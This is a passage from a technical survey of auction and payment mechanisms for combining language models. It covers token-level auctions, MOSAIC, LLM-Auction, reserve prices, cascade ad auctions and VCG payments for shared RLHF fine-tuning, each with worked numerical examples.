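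If party 1 had bid nothing, the first token would have stayed at 0.5, so its bid moved that token away from what it wants. But the bid also moved the other two tokens closer to what it wants, and its KL loss dropped from 0.42 to 0.11. Robust preferences don't rank the two mixtures. Duetting and colleagues therefore consider the log-linear rule reasonable for parties whose preferences follow this KL loss, but their payment rule requires a monotone rule.

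Sampling a token under the linear rule also takes little compute, because the mechanism can pick one party at random, with odds proportional to the bids, and sample from that party's model alone. It still has to query every model to calculate the payments.

### Critical-bid payments

In Vickrey's auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The token auction has no winner, because a higher bid only shifts the probabilities of the tokens. Duetting and colleagues therefore fix the random draw, so that the token depends only on the bids, and look for the bid at which the token changes.

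The paper first sorts the tokens from one party's point of view. A token is undersampled if, when this party bids zero, the mixture gives it no more probability than the party wants. Otherwise it is oversampled. The method then requires a sampler that, for each draw, outputs one particular oversampled token when the party bids below some threshold and one particular undersampled token when it bids at or above that threshold. The paper calls this stable sampling and proves that every monotone rule allows it when parties have robust preferences. The party pays the threshold, called the critical bid, if the undersampled token comes up and pays nothing otherwise.

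In the example with bids of 2 and 1, party 1 wants A 80% of the time and would get it 30% of the time if it bid nothing. A is therefore undersampled, and the other token, B, is oversampled. If party 1 bids $b$, the linear rule gives B a probability of

$$q_B(b) = \frac{0.2\,b + 0.7}{b + 1}$$

For the two-token case, the paper's mechanism draws a number $r$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and outputs the oversampled token if its probability is above $r$. With $r = 0.5$, the token changes from B to A at $b = 2/3$, where $q_B(b) = 0.5$. Party 1 bid 2, which is above this threshold, so it gets A and pays the threshold amount, 0.67.

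| Random draw | Party 1's critical bid | Token when party 1 bids 2 | Party 1 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No bid is high enough | B | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4 | B | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | A | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | A | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | A | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | A | 0 |

At a draw of 0.8, party 1 would have got A even with a bid of zero, so it pays nothing. Averaged over all draws, it pays about 0.22 per token. The general formula for the expected payment is

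$$z_i(b_i) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{b_i} \Big( \|q(b') - p_i\|_1 - \|q(b_i) - p_i\|_1 \Big)\, db'$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the gaps between two distributions over all tokens. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would make the charge negative.) A party pays for how much closer its bid brings the mixture to its wish, and if the other models already agree with its own, it pays nothing.

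Honest bidding is the best choice for a party if each switch from an oversampled to an undersampled token is worth the same sum $v$ to it. For any draw, the party then wants the switch if the critical bid is below $v$. Bidding exactly $v$ achieves this, so Vickrey's argument carries over. However, robust preferences determine only which mixtures are better, not how much money the improvement is worth. Without a further assumption such as a constant $v$, a party has no true value to bid, and the two properties above are weaker than strategyproofness.

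Duetting and colleagues also found monotone rules for which no sampler is stable for all parties at once. Each party's expected payment is the same under every sampler that is stable for that party, so the mechanism can still calculate each payment separately.

### The demonstration

Duetting and colleagues tested both mixing rules on a version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, that they had modified to read out its token probabilities. Two invented advertisers, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort, each wanted to promote a trip to Hawaii. The researchers gave one model two different prompts instead of training two models. Each prompt described the model as an expert at combining two ads and asked for a one-sentence ad, one for the flight and the other for the resort.

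| Alpha's share of the bids | Brands in the text, linear rule | Brands in the text, log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha | Alpha |
| 0.75 | Both, in separate slogans | Alpha |
| 0.6 | Both | Alpha |
| 0.55 | Both | Alpha |
| 0.5 | Both | Both |
| 0.45 | Both | Both |
| 0.4 | Both | Beta |
| 0.25 | Beta | Beta |
| 0 | Beta | Beta |

The texts shift from one advertiser to the other as the bids change, and most of the joint ads read naturally. The log-linear rule produced joint ads only when the bids were nearly equal. These results are weak evidence, though, because they list one text per setting, and both prompts already included an instruction to combine two ads. The model also made up offers that neither prompt contained and that a real advertiser might have to honour, such as a week at the resort for $1000, a free fourth night and 20% off all flights.

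### Handing over a false model

The design assumes that each party hands over its true model. Duetting and Zuo explicitly assume that parties may bid strategically but report their distributions truthfully. They consider this realistic because a language model encodes preferences in a way that is hard to interpret. Duetting and colleagues likewise think it implausible that a party could get a better text by tampering with its token probabilities.

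In the two-token example, however, party 1 can gain by lying about its model. It wants A 80% of the time and gets it 63% of the time. If it submits a model that always picks A and still bids 2, it gets A 77% of the time, which is closer to what it wants. If it submits the same false model but bids about 0.91, it gets A 63% of the time, as before, but its expected payment falls from 0.22 to 0.12 per token. With this lower bid, it gains whatever its values are, because it gets the same mixture for less. Groups can gain from the same kind of exaggeration when they report rewards for fine-tuning.

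To find the exact bid of 0.91, a bidder would need to know the rival's bid and model, and a real text has many steps and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The paper's reply is plausible for finely calculated lies of this kind, but much less convincing for crude ones. In the paper's demonstration, each party's "model" is just a prompt, and an advertiser could easily add an instruction never to mention another brand.

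### Pricing tokens when parties care about texts

Dütting and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token approach looks counterintuitive, because advertisers care about the finished ad rather than each word in it. They reply that language models themselves encode preferences over only the next token and do not plan ahead, so a model is already a compressed version of its owner's preferences over whole texts. They repeat this reply in the 2025 summary.

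But a model's next-token probabilities describe the text it would write alone, and in the auction other models write part of the text. Suppose party 1 wants "hot soup" half the time and "cold beer" half the time. Party 2 always wants "cold beer", and its model continues with "beer" after any adjective. If party 1 bids nothing, the text is always "cold beer", which party 1 likes. With equal bids, the linear rule starts with "hot" 25% of the time, and half of those texts continue with "beer", so one text in eight is "hot beer", which neither party wants. The linear rule is monotone for each token, but here a higher bid does not give party 1 a robustly better distribution over whole texts.

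A single bid also applies equally to every token, so an advertiser pays as much for shifting the choice between "magic" and "beauty" as for an equally large shift towards its own brand name. Later auctions, including MOSAIC, avoid these problems by having parties compare whole replies.

### Consensus statements without bids

Token-by-token aggregation does not require money. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use it to write statements for groups of people who disagree. Each person writes an opinion, and a language model prompted with that opinion represents them. A statement's value to that person is the probability their model gives to the whole statement. Everyone counts equally, whereas in the token auction a party that bids twice as much gets twice the weight.

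The first method chooses a lottery over complete statements that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected values. Suppose two people value statement X at 1 and statement Y at 0, and a third values X at 0 and Y at 1. If X is chosen with probability $x$, the product is $x \cdot x \cdot (1 - x)$, which is highest at $x = 2/3$. Maximising the sum of values would always choose X and leave the third person with nothing.

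A lottery that maximises Nash welfare is always in the ex-ante core, meaning that no subgroup would do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it as it likes. Here the third person's share is one third, which would get her Y a third of the time, and the lottery already gives her that. Blair and Larson then derive each next token's probability from the lottery. This method would never write "hot beer", because it starts from complete statements.

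The method's drawback is that it has to list every possible statement. Even with three options per token, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible statements of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson tested the core property on statements of only four tokens, which gave 81 possibilities. They suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at a time to shorten the list, but prove that this can lose any amount of Nash welfare because it may discard the statement that everyone likes.

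Without payments, people can still have reasons to misreport. Doubling all of one's values gains nothing, because it does not change which lottery maximizes Nash welfare, but understating the value of a compromise can help. Suppose one person values X at 1 and Y at 0, another values Y at 1 and X at 0, and both value a compromise Z at 0.6. If both report honestly, Z is always chosen. If the first person claims to value Z at only 0.45, the best lottery gives X a 9% chance and Z a 91% chance, and that person's true expected value rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

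Blair and Larson's second method is designed to write a single statement that is as acceptable as possible to the least satisfied person. It uses beam search, which extends several partial statements at once and keeps the best few after every token. Blair and Larson measure success by the statement's perplexity under the least satisfied person's model. A perplexity of 4 means this model gave each token a probability of about 1/4 on average, so lower is better.

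On three issues, beam search scored 2.87 on average. Drawing four complete statements and keeping the best scored 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements and revises them after criticism, scored 9.67. The comparison is biased towards beam search, because the same Llama model wrote the statements, guided the search and scored them.

It is less certain whether such scores reflect what people want. Blair and Larson compared the models' probabilities with the ratings that 42 people had given to statements about abortion. The correlation was fairly low, although it rose when the model was given more of each person's written opinion. The low correlation is also a problem for the token auction, which relies on each party's model to represent that party's preferences.

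In further tests with Gemma, another language model, searching over tokens lost its advantage. Drawing 50 complete statements and keeping the best scored 7.43, slightly better than beam search at 7.84 (lower is better). The gap was larger when Llama scored Gemma's statements, at 7.58 against 10.16. The best of 50 also ranked higher when GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on each person's behalf.

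## Auctions over whole replies, from 2024

In the token auction, advertisers pay for one token at a time, although they care about the finished text. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out that an advertiser might win every token of a sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii, up to the words "book via", and then lose the next token, which would have been its name. The advertiser would then have paid for a sentence that doesn't benefit its brand.

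In the MOSAIC auction, advertisers put a value on complete replies. This makes VCG payments hard to use, because they make honest bidding the best choice only if the platform picks the best outcome. No platform can search all possible replies to a query or fine-tune a new model for each query. Most of the auctions proposed since 2024 are attempts to get around this problem.

### How MOSAIC chooses a reply

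MOSAIC has the same KL-penalised target as fine-tuning on several rewards. It uses closeness to the reference model as a proxy for usefulness to the user. It approximates the target for one query at a time, without changing the models.

MOSAIC starts by having a model write a list of candidate replies. The reference model hardly ever names a brand, so its candidates would be worth little to the advertisers. MOSAIC therefore adds an instruction to try to mention each advertiser, with a short factual description that the advertiser supplies. The model with this instruction is the generator, $\pi_{\text{gen}}$.

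Each advertiser then reports a reward for each candidate, which is far less work than valuing every possible reply. An advertiser with its own language model $\pi_i$ can derive these rewards from it, because a fine-tuned model implies a reward proportional to $\log(\pi_i(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. But as in the token auction, the model's probabilities don't show how much money a unit of this reward is worth.

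Finally, the mechanism draws one candidate $y$ from the list, with odds proportional to the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)}\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i r_i(y)\Big)$$

The exponential also appears in the closed form for fine-tuning. The fraction is an importance sampling correction. The generator produces replies that name brands more often than the reference model does, so the rule scales down the weight of those replies in the same proportion. Soumalias and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution converges to the optimal one as the number of candidates grows.

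Suppose λ = 1 and a user asks how to learn an instrument online. The advertisers are MusicMastery, which offers lessons, and InstaTune, which sells instruments. Both come from the paper, but the numbers here are invented.

| Candidate reply | Reference probability ÷ generator probability | MusicMastery's reward | InstaTune's reward | Weight | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, names MusicMastery | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3.69 | 52% |
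| B, names InstaTune | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.36 | 19% |
| C, names neither | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 28% |

### Rochet payments

In 1987 the economist Jean-Charles Rochet worked out which decision rules allow strategyproof payments, and MOSAIC's payments follow his method. They start from the expected utility that an honest advertiser should end up with:

$$U_i = \lambda \log \frac{\sum_y w(y)}{\sum_y w_{-i}(y)}$$

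Here $w_{-i}$ is the weight without advertiser $i$'s rewards, and both sums run over the candidates. The advertiser pays its expected reward minus $U_i$.

In the example, the weights add up to 7.05. Without MusicMastery's rewards, A's weight drops to 0.5 and the total to 3.86. MusicMastery's utility is therefore log(7.05/3.86), or 0.60. Its expected reward is 2 × 0.52, or 1.05, so it pays 0.44. InstaTune pays 0.06 by the same calculation. The charge is the same whichever reply the mechanism draws, so MusicMastery pays 0.44 even in the 48% of cases where the user doesn't see its name.

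MusicMastery could report something other than 2 for reply A, but it would lose by doing so:

| Reported reward for A | Chance of A | Payment | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 2 (honest) | 52% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The general proof is short. As a function of the advertiser's rewards, $U_i$ is convex (it curves upwards), and its slope with respect to the reward for a reply equals that reply's probability. An advertiser with true rewards $r$ that reports $\hat r$ gets

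$$U_i(\hat r) + \sum_y \pi_{\hat r}(y)\,\big(r(y) - \hat r(y)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\hat r}$ gives the probabilities that follow from the false report. This expression is the height at $r$ of the straight line that touches the curve at $\hat r$. A convex curve never lies below such a line, so the lie never yields more than $U_i(r)$.

This argument works for any list of candidates, so MOSAIC is strategyproof even with a short list, although a short list makes the reply worse for the platform's objective. The advertisers' reports must not affect the list, and they don't, because the generator writes the replies before anyone scores them. The descriptions do affect the list, so Soumalias and colleagues want them to be easy to verify.

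Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG because it requires finding the best distribution over all replies, but their payments are the VCG payments for a smaller problem, in which the platform can choose only among distributions over the listed candidates. MOSAIC solves this problem exactly. MusicMastery's payment of 0.44 consists of 0.16 for InstaTune's loss and 0.28 for the larger KL penalty. An advertiser with no rivals still pays because of the KL penalty, so MusicMastery would owe 0.47 without InstaTune.

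### What "almost" individually rational means

An honest advertiser that values every candidate at zero or more never has negative expected utility, and one that values them all at zero pays nothing. Soumalias and colleagues call the mechanism "almost" individually rational because rewards can be negative. The log ratio above is negative whenever the advertiser's model assigns a reply less probability than the reference model does. If a third firm valued all three candidates at −1, it would not change the odds and would pay nothing, but its utility would be −1.

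No fixed rebate could prevent this, since rewards have no lower limit. A rebate that depended on the advertiser's own report would destroy strategyproofness.

The firm would gain nothing by staying away, however, because the user would see the same replies. When the list of candidates is fixed, an honest advertiser does at least as well as it would by staying out, because staying out is equivalent to reporting zero for everything, and honesty is never worse than any other report. This no longer holds when joining the auction changes the list, as it does when the generator starts producing replies meant to mention the newcomer.

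The denominator in $U_i$ is an offset that Soumalias and colleagues added to the basic Rochet payment. Without it, every advertiser would get the same utility, so a VPN company would gain as much from a music student's question as the music school. Many firms like it would then join the auction and make the candidate replies worse.

### What the MOSAIC experiments measured

Soumalias and colleagues ran MOSAIC on 50 queries, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random seeds, using Llama 2 7B as the reference model. They considered no earlier mechanism comparable, so their baseline was MOSAIC with the reference model writing the candidates. With four candidates from the brand-aware generator, MOSAIC produced replies that were more probable under the optimal distribution than the baseline's replies with 20 candidates. The baseline did not raise the advertisers' rewards. The offset raised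 the correlation between an advertiser's reward and its utility from 0.4 to 0.8.

With 20 candidates, the brand-aware version scored nearly as well as the estimate for a reply drawn directly from the optimum. That score had to be estimated because sampling from the true optimum would have required training a model for every query. Runs with five and ten advertisers also needed about 20 candidates.

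Generating 20 candidates took 60.5 seconds on one GPU, against 12 seconds for a single reply. The often-repeated figure of "five queries" comes from this comparison and excludes the time the advertisers' models take to score the candidates. By the paper's formula, MOSAIC takes 4,060 model runs for a 200-token reply with 20 candidates and two advertisers, while the token auction would take 400. MOSAIC takes fewer runs than the token auction only when there are more than about 20 advertisers.

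The experiments measured a reply's usefulness to the user by its probability under the reference model, and no people rated the replies. The brand-aware replies scored lower on this measure than the reference model's own replies, as expected from a mechanism that trades usefulness against ad value.

### When advertisers know something about the users

MOSAIC assumes that each advertiser knows its own rewards and has no information useful to the others. But a hotel chain may know what kind of traveller asks a certain question, which affects how much a mention is worth to every advertiser. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, study mechanisms that must collect both preferences and this kind of information.

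Ordinary VCG payments fail here because an advertiser can profit by lying about the users. Suppose a lodge and a water park compete for the one recommendation in a reply. The lodge values it at 3. The park values it at 4 if the users are mostly families and at 1 if they aren't. They are mostly families, but only the lodge knows this. If the lodge tells the truth, the park wins. If the lodge claims that few users are families, the platform calculates that the park loses only 1, recommends the lodge and charges it 1, so the lodge gains 2 by lying.

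Bergemann and colleagues prove that in some cases no mechanism can avoid this problem if its payments depend only on what the parties report, even when each party's information is a single number. They solve it by setting the payments after users have seen the reply, when the platform can learn from clicks, follow-up questions and reading times. In the example, the platform would discover that the users were families and charge the lodge 4, so the lie would cost the lodge 1.

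If the data fully reveal the truth, the data-driven VCG payments make honesty a posterior equilibrium, in which honesty is each party's best choice as long as the others are honest, even once it knows what they reported. This is weaker than strategyproofness. A noisy but unbiased estimate is also enough if values rise in proportion to the quantity it estimates. In other cases, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the platform collects more data.

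For language models, Bergemann and colleagues maximise the total reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model, and include that penalty in each party's payment. They present this as a difference from MOSAIC, but MOSAIC's payments with the offset also include such a penalty (the 0.28 above). Their results are theorems, and they do not offer a practical way to find the best distribution over replies.

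### Training the model to read bids

MOSAIC generates extra candidate replies for every query. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, is designed for a service with heavy traffic, so it does the extra computation once, during training. The prompt contains the query, a user profile, all the candidate ads and their bids, and the model writes one reply that already takes the bids into account.

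The objective is the sum of each advertiser's value per click times its click rate, minus a penalty for badly inserted or excessive ads and a KL penalty. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the platform shows the current model's replies to users and uses their behaviour to fit a click predictor. In the second, it samples several replies per query, scores them by bids times predicted clicks, and trains the model to favour the best-scoring one. Each round uses new bids so that the model doesn't memorise particular ones.

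Zhao and colleagues prove that a higher bid never lowers an advertiser's expected clicks under the optimal version of this rule. Strategyproof payments therefore exist, but the platform would have to sum over all possible replies to calculate them exactly. Zhao and colleagues instead use a first-price rule, under which an advertiser pays its bid for each click.

An advertiser that maximises value minus payment should then bid below its value, by an amount that depends on how strongly the bid affects the reply. Suppose a single advertiser values a mention at 4, λ = 1, the reference model mentions it half the time, and every mention brings a click. If it bids 4, its payment equals the value it receives, so it gains nothing. Its best bid is about 0.79, which gets it a mention 69% of the time. With strategyproof payments it would bid 4, appear 98% of the time and pay slightly more per reply (0.60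 instead of 0.55). Both sides are therefore worse off under the simpler rule.

The first-price rule does make honest bidding the best choice for another kind of advertiser, one that wants as much value as possible while earning a minimum return on its spending. If a click is worth 4 and the advertiser insists on a return of 2 for every 1 spent, it should bid 2. A higher bid would push the return below that minimum, and a lower one would bring fewer clicks. This result also assumes the optimal rule, which a trained model only approximates. In the experiments, clicks had no meaningful relation to bids before training, but after three rounds of training, higher bids consistently brought more clicks.

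To measure revenue, Zhao and colleagues simulated users with a language model, using 3,000 invented profiles and 15,000 queries. They used 100 real ads from an e-commerce platform, and Qwen3 4B generated the replies. The baselines included MOSAIC and an auction by Hajiaghayi and co-authors that places ads using a retrieval system.

| Method | Revenue per query | Clicks per ad shown | Ads per reply |
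|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70 | 44% | 4.4 |
| Retrieval auction | 82 | 44% | 3.0 |
| MOSAIC | 107 | 55% | 3.3 |
| LLM-Auction | 171 | 76% | 2.4 |

LLM-Auction earned 60% more than MOSAIC while showing fewer ads, but two features of the test favour it. It learned from the same simulated users who later judged it, although Zhao and colleagues report that it also did well when they changed how those users behaved. The revenue figures are also clicks multiplied by fixed bids. Real advertisers would lower their bids under a first-price rule, so the revenue figure of 171 is not a forecast of income.

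### A reserve price from the answer without ads

Some auctions use fixed ad texts, so an advertiser can only misreport a number. Soumalias and colleagues describe one by Dubey and co-authors, in which a language model merges several ads into a summary and bidders compete for prominence. In the retrieval auction that Zhao and colleagues used as a baseline, ads compete for each segment of a reply, such as a sentence, and every segment must contain an ad, even if the ads fit the question poorly.

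Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, let ordinary content compete for each segment as well. This organic content might be a Wikipedia page with no sponsor. They add its value to the advertisers' value in social welfare and ask which ads increase the total. An ad qualifies if its bid is at least

$$\text{reserve}_i = \frac{\hat f(q_0)}{q_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the ad's relevance to the query, $q_0$ is the relevance of the organic content, and $\hat f$ turns the latter into a value. A less relevant ad needs a higher bid, and a good organic answer raises the bar for all ads.

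One of Han and Dai's test queries is about what to visit on a trip to Hawaii. The organic content has a relevance of $q_0 = 0.80$, and they set $\hat f(q_0) = 2q_0^{0.8}$, which comes to 1.67.

| Ad | Relevance | Bid | Reserve price | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunWing Airlines | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | Yes |
| TropicStay | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | Yes |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | No |
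| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | No |

A KL-penalised lottery then picks one source for the sentence, with relevance in the role of the reference model. With these numbers, SunWing gets the first sentence about 30% of the time, and TropicStay and the organic content get it about 35% each. The winner pays according to Roger Myerson's formula for single-number bids, which is the bid times the probability of winning, minus the area under the curve of that probability as the bid rises from the reserve price to its actual level. In a second version, the platform chooses the best set of ads for the whole reply and charges VCG payments. The reserve price helps here too, because two qualifying ads plus the organic content leave only eight sets to compare.

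Han and Dai prove that both versions are strategyproof and individually rational if click rates are proportional to relevance. The first proof covers one sentence at a time. In a variant that uses each ad only once per reply, an advertiser might prefer to lose the auction for the first sentence and win a cheaper one later, and the theorem does not rule this out.

Han and Dai compared their auctions with the older retrieval auction over 100 trials of the Hawaii query. Replies stayed closer in meaning to a reply without ads, and revenue per ad rose from 1.13 to 1.64. But the new auction showed fewer ads, about 2.15 in three sentences instead of 3. Multiplying average revenue per ad by the average number of ads gives roughly 3.5 per reply, against 3.4 for the older auction. For the variant that uses each ad once, the new auction gives 2.7 against 3.2, so the platform would earn less. The 1.64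 is also close to 1.67, the reserve price times relevance in the first sentence. Much of the gain per ad therefore seems to come from a value of organic content that Han and Dai chose. They suggest that future work estimate this value from user behavior.

### Searching in advance with unfinished replies

In *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the platform pick a strength level for each advertiser every hour or every day, instead of holding an auction for each query. The levels range from complete exclusion to heavy promotion and apply to all replies until the platform next sets them. In their example, a restaurant in a food court appears as one of two options at low strength. At high strength, the reply includes the claim that anyone who skips the restaurant's curry will regret it.

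The objective is the advertisers' value plus the user's value, averaged over many users. With four restaurants and five levels there are 625 combinations, and the platform would have to generate many replies to evaluate even one of them. Liu and colleagues save computation by judging the openings of replies first. One version of their search tries all combinations on short openings, drops the weaker ones and tests the rest on longer text. Another version fits a statistical model that predicts the value of untested combinations from tested ones. In simulations, their approach did better than searches that use only complete replies, and the best version depended on the computing budget.

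The platform uses VCG payments, so it must also find the best combination with each advertiser left out in turn. It does this by reusing the replies it has already evaluated. Because the search may miss the best combination, honesty is only approximately the best choice for an advertiser, and the possible gain from lying depends on the size of the search errors. MOSAIC avoids this problem by optimising exactly over a short list.

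When a VCG mechanism includes the user's value, advertisers pay for making the reply worse for the user. Suppose a restaurant gains 7 from heavy promotion and 3 from a mild mention, while the user gets 2 from a reply with heavy promotion and 5 from any other. Heavy promotion has the higher total value, 9 against 8, so the platform chooses it and charges the restaurant 3 for the user's loss. The platform keeps this payment rather than passing it to the user.

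Liu and colleagues propose getting the values from language models fine-tuned to represent each advertiser and the user. Each advertiser would supply the training data for its own model, so it could lie about its values by slanting that data.

### Ads that take clicks from each other

A long reply, such as a travel guide, can mention sponsors in several places. In a cascade model, the user reads the ads in order and stops after the first click, so each ad reduces clicks on later ones. Jiang, Gao and Cai (2026), in *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content*, give each pair of ad and position its own click rate. No known algorithm finds the best arrangement in a reasonable time, so exact VCG is impractical here as well. Earlier algorithms for this setting either lacked a proof that higher bids never reduce expected clicks or lost more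 welfare as the number of positions grew.

Jiang and colleagues' mechanism assigns ads to positions, chooses one to come last and leaves out each of the others with a certain probability. Suppose three ads would get click rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 if shown alone. If the platform always shows all three in that order, the rates become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.18. The mechanism instead shows the first ad 53% of the time, the second 71% of the time and the third always. Each ad then gets 10/19 of the clicks it would get alone, for rates of 0.26, 0.21 and 0.32.

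Showing fewer ads wastes some clicks. If a click is worth 1 to every advertiser, welfare in this example is 0.79 instead of 0.88. In return, the expected welfare of every such lottery has a simple formula:

$$\frac{\sum_e v_e\,p_e}{1 + \sum_{e \neq d} p_e}$$

Here $v_e$ is an ad's value per click, $p_e$ is its click rate when shown alone, and $d$ is the ad that comes last. The platform can find the best lottery of this kind exactly with linear programming, which is standard and fast. Since bids don't affect which lotteries are available, exact optimisation makes honest bidding possible, as it does with MOSAIC's list of candidates.

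With standard payments, the mechanism is truthful in expectation, meaning that an honest bid gives the bidder the highest average utility over the lottery. Jiang and colleagues prove that it always achieves at least half of the best possible welfare (a "2-approximation"). Another group independently reached the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the platform knows the click rates and can reorder the ads, though reordering may be difficult in a text with a fixed structure. The tests of welfare and speed used synthetic data.

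### Costs, guarantees and the user

| Design | When honesty is the best choice | Cost per reply | How the objective counts the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | Always, on average over the draw | About 20 candidates, plus scoring | Closeness to the reference model |
| Bergemann and colleagues | If the others are honest and the data are good enough | No tested procedure | Closeness to the reference model |
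| LLM-Auction | Only for advertisers with a target return, under the optimal rule | One reply, after costly training | KL penalty and a limit on ads |
| Han and Dai | Always, within one auction | One reply, plus small auctions | A preset value for organic content |
| Liu and colleagues | Approximately | One reply, after a periodic search | An estimate by a language model |
| Jiang and colleagues | Always, on average over the lottery | No extra replies, some linear programs | Not at all |

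LLM-Auction and the periodic search have the weakest guarantees, but of the designs that let a model weave ads freely into its text, they need the least compute at serving time. When ad texts are fixed, strategyproofness takes little compute because each advertiser reports only one number. MOSAIC lets advertisers report a value for any text, so it has to generate and score many replies.

Users don't report their preferences in any of the six mechanisms. A platform that uses MOSAIC can choose how much weight to give users by changing λ, and Han and Dai's platform can do the same through the value it assigns to organic content. In LLM-Auction, a click counts in favour of a reply even if the text was misleading, unless the platform adds a separate penalty for deception. Zhao and colleagues note that commercial services mostly keep ads in fixed slots outside the reply, where users can more easily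 recognise and ignore them.

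## Payments that make reward reports truthful in shared fine-tuning, 2024 to 2025

Groups that share a fine-tuned model settle their disagreement once, before anyone uses the model, whereas in the auctions above the platform sells influence one reply or one period at a time. Sun and colleagues posted a paper on payments for this shared case in 2024 and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They adapt the VCG payment so that no group can gain by lying about its rewards or its size. The theory works for most standard penalties, but computing the exact payments requires one extra training run for every group.

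### The RLHF Game

In Sun and colleagues' RLHF Game, a provider owns a reference model that gives every possible reply a positive probability. Group $i$ has $w_i$ members who share the reward model $r_i$, and only the group knows $w_i$ and $r_i$. The provider announces a training rule and a payment rule. Each group then reports a reward model and a size, and the provider trains one model and charges each group once. A member of group $i$ values a model $\pi$ at $v_i(\pi)$, the expected reward of the model's replies under $r_i$. Every member can use the model, so the group's value is $w_i v_i(\pi)$.

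The training rule picks the model that maximises

$$W(\pi) = \sum_i w_i v_i(\pi) - D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The choice $f(x) = \lambda x \log x$ gives the KL penalty. Another common choice, $f(x) = \lambda (x-1)^2$, gives the χ² penalty, which grows with the square of each reply's relative change in probability. The theory treats one prompt at a time and assumes that training finds the best model exactly.

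### Why lies pay when influence is free

If groups are not charged for influence, a group can gain by misreporting its rewards. The proof has the group add a small amount to its reported reward for its favourite reply and subtract the same amount from its least favourite, so that its reported rewards still sum to 1. The trained model then produces the favourite more often and the least favourite less often. The other replies either all become rarer or all become more common, because the group's report about them has not changed. If they become rarer, probability has shifted from every other reply to the favourite. If they become more common, probability has shifted from the least favourite to every other reply. The group's expected reward rises in both cases, so it can gain without knowing what anyone else will report.

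A group that already values its worst reply at zero cannot push that reply any lower, but it can misreport a reply in the middle. Sun and colleagues derive a quantity $t(z)$ whose sign shows which way to lie about reply $z$. For the KL penalty, their formula simplifies to

$$t(z) = \frac{r_i(z) - v_i(\pi)}{\lambda}$$

The group gains by overstating any reply that it likes more than the trained model's average reply, and by understating any that it likes less. Suppose it values three replies at 1, 0.6 and 0. If the honest outcome gives it an average of 0.5, it should overstate the middle reply. If the average is 0.7, it should understate it. This lie takes some knowledge of what the other groups will report, since their reports affect the average. (If rewards must sum to 1, the group also has to adjust another reward to compensate, and the theorem then needs further conditions.)

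In the running example, two groups want opposite answers, A and B, and group 1's rewards for them are (1, 0). There is no middle reply whose reward group 1 could misreport, so the only lie that can help it is one about its size.

### The affine-maximiser payment

The training objective contains a penalty that belongs to none of the groups, so the standard VCG formula doesn't directly apply. Sun and colleagues simply include the penalty in the calculation. Write $W_{-i}(\pi)$ for the objective without group $i$'s value but with the whole penalty, $\pi^*$ for the model trained on all the reports, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the model that the provider would have trained without group $i$. The group pays

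$$p_i = W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi^*)$$

Economists call this an affine-maximiser payment. It is the ordinary VCG payment with the provider added as a participant whose only known interest is staying close to the reference model. The treasury had a similar role in the bridge example.

To see why honesty is best, suppose that group $i$'s report, true or false, leads to the model $\pi$. The group's utility is

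$$u_i = w_i v_i(\pi) - p_i = w_i v_i(\pi) + W_{-i}(\pi) - W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) = W(\pi) - W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})$$

where $W$ counts the group's true value. As in any VCG mechanism, the group's report cannot change the last term, so the group wants the model with the highest $W(\pi)$, which the provider chooses if the group is honest. The argument covers false rewards, false sizes and any combination of the two.

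The mechanism is also individually rational. By definition, $\pi^*$ scores at least as high on $W$ as $\pi_{-i}$ does, so an honest group's utility is at least $w_i v_i(\pi_{-i})$. This is what the group would get if it stayed out, paid nothing and used the model trained for the others. This amount cannot be negative because Sun and colleagues do not allow negative rewards.

Researchers also use the same subtraction to train teams of AI agents. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, the "difference reward" credits each agent with the difference its presence makes to the team, which makes training less noisy.

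### The payments in the running example

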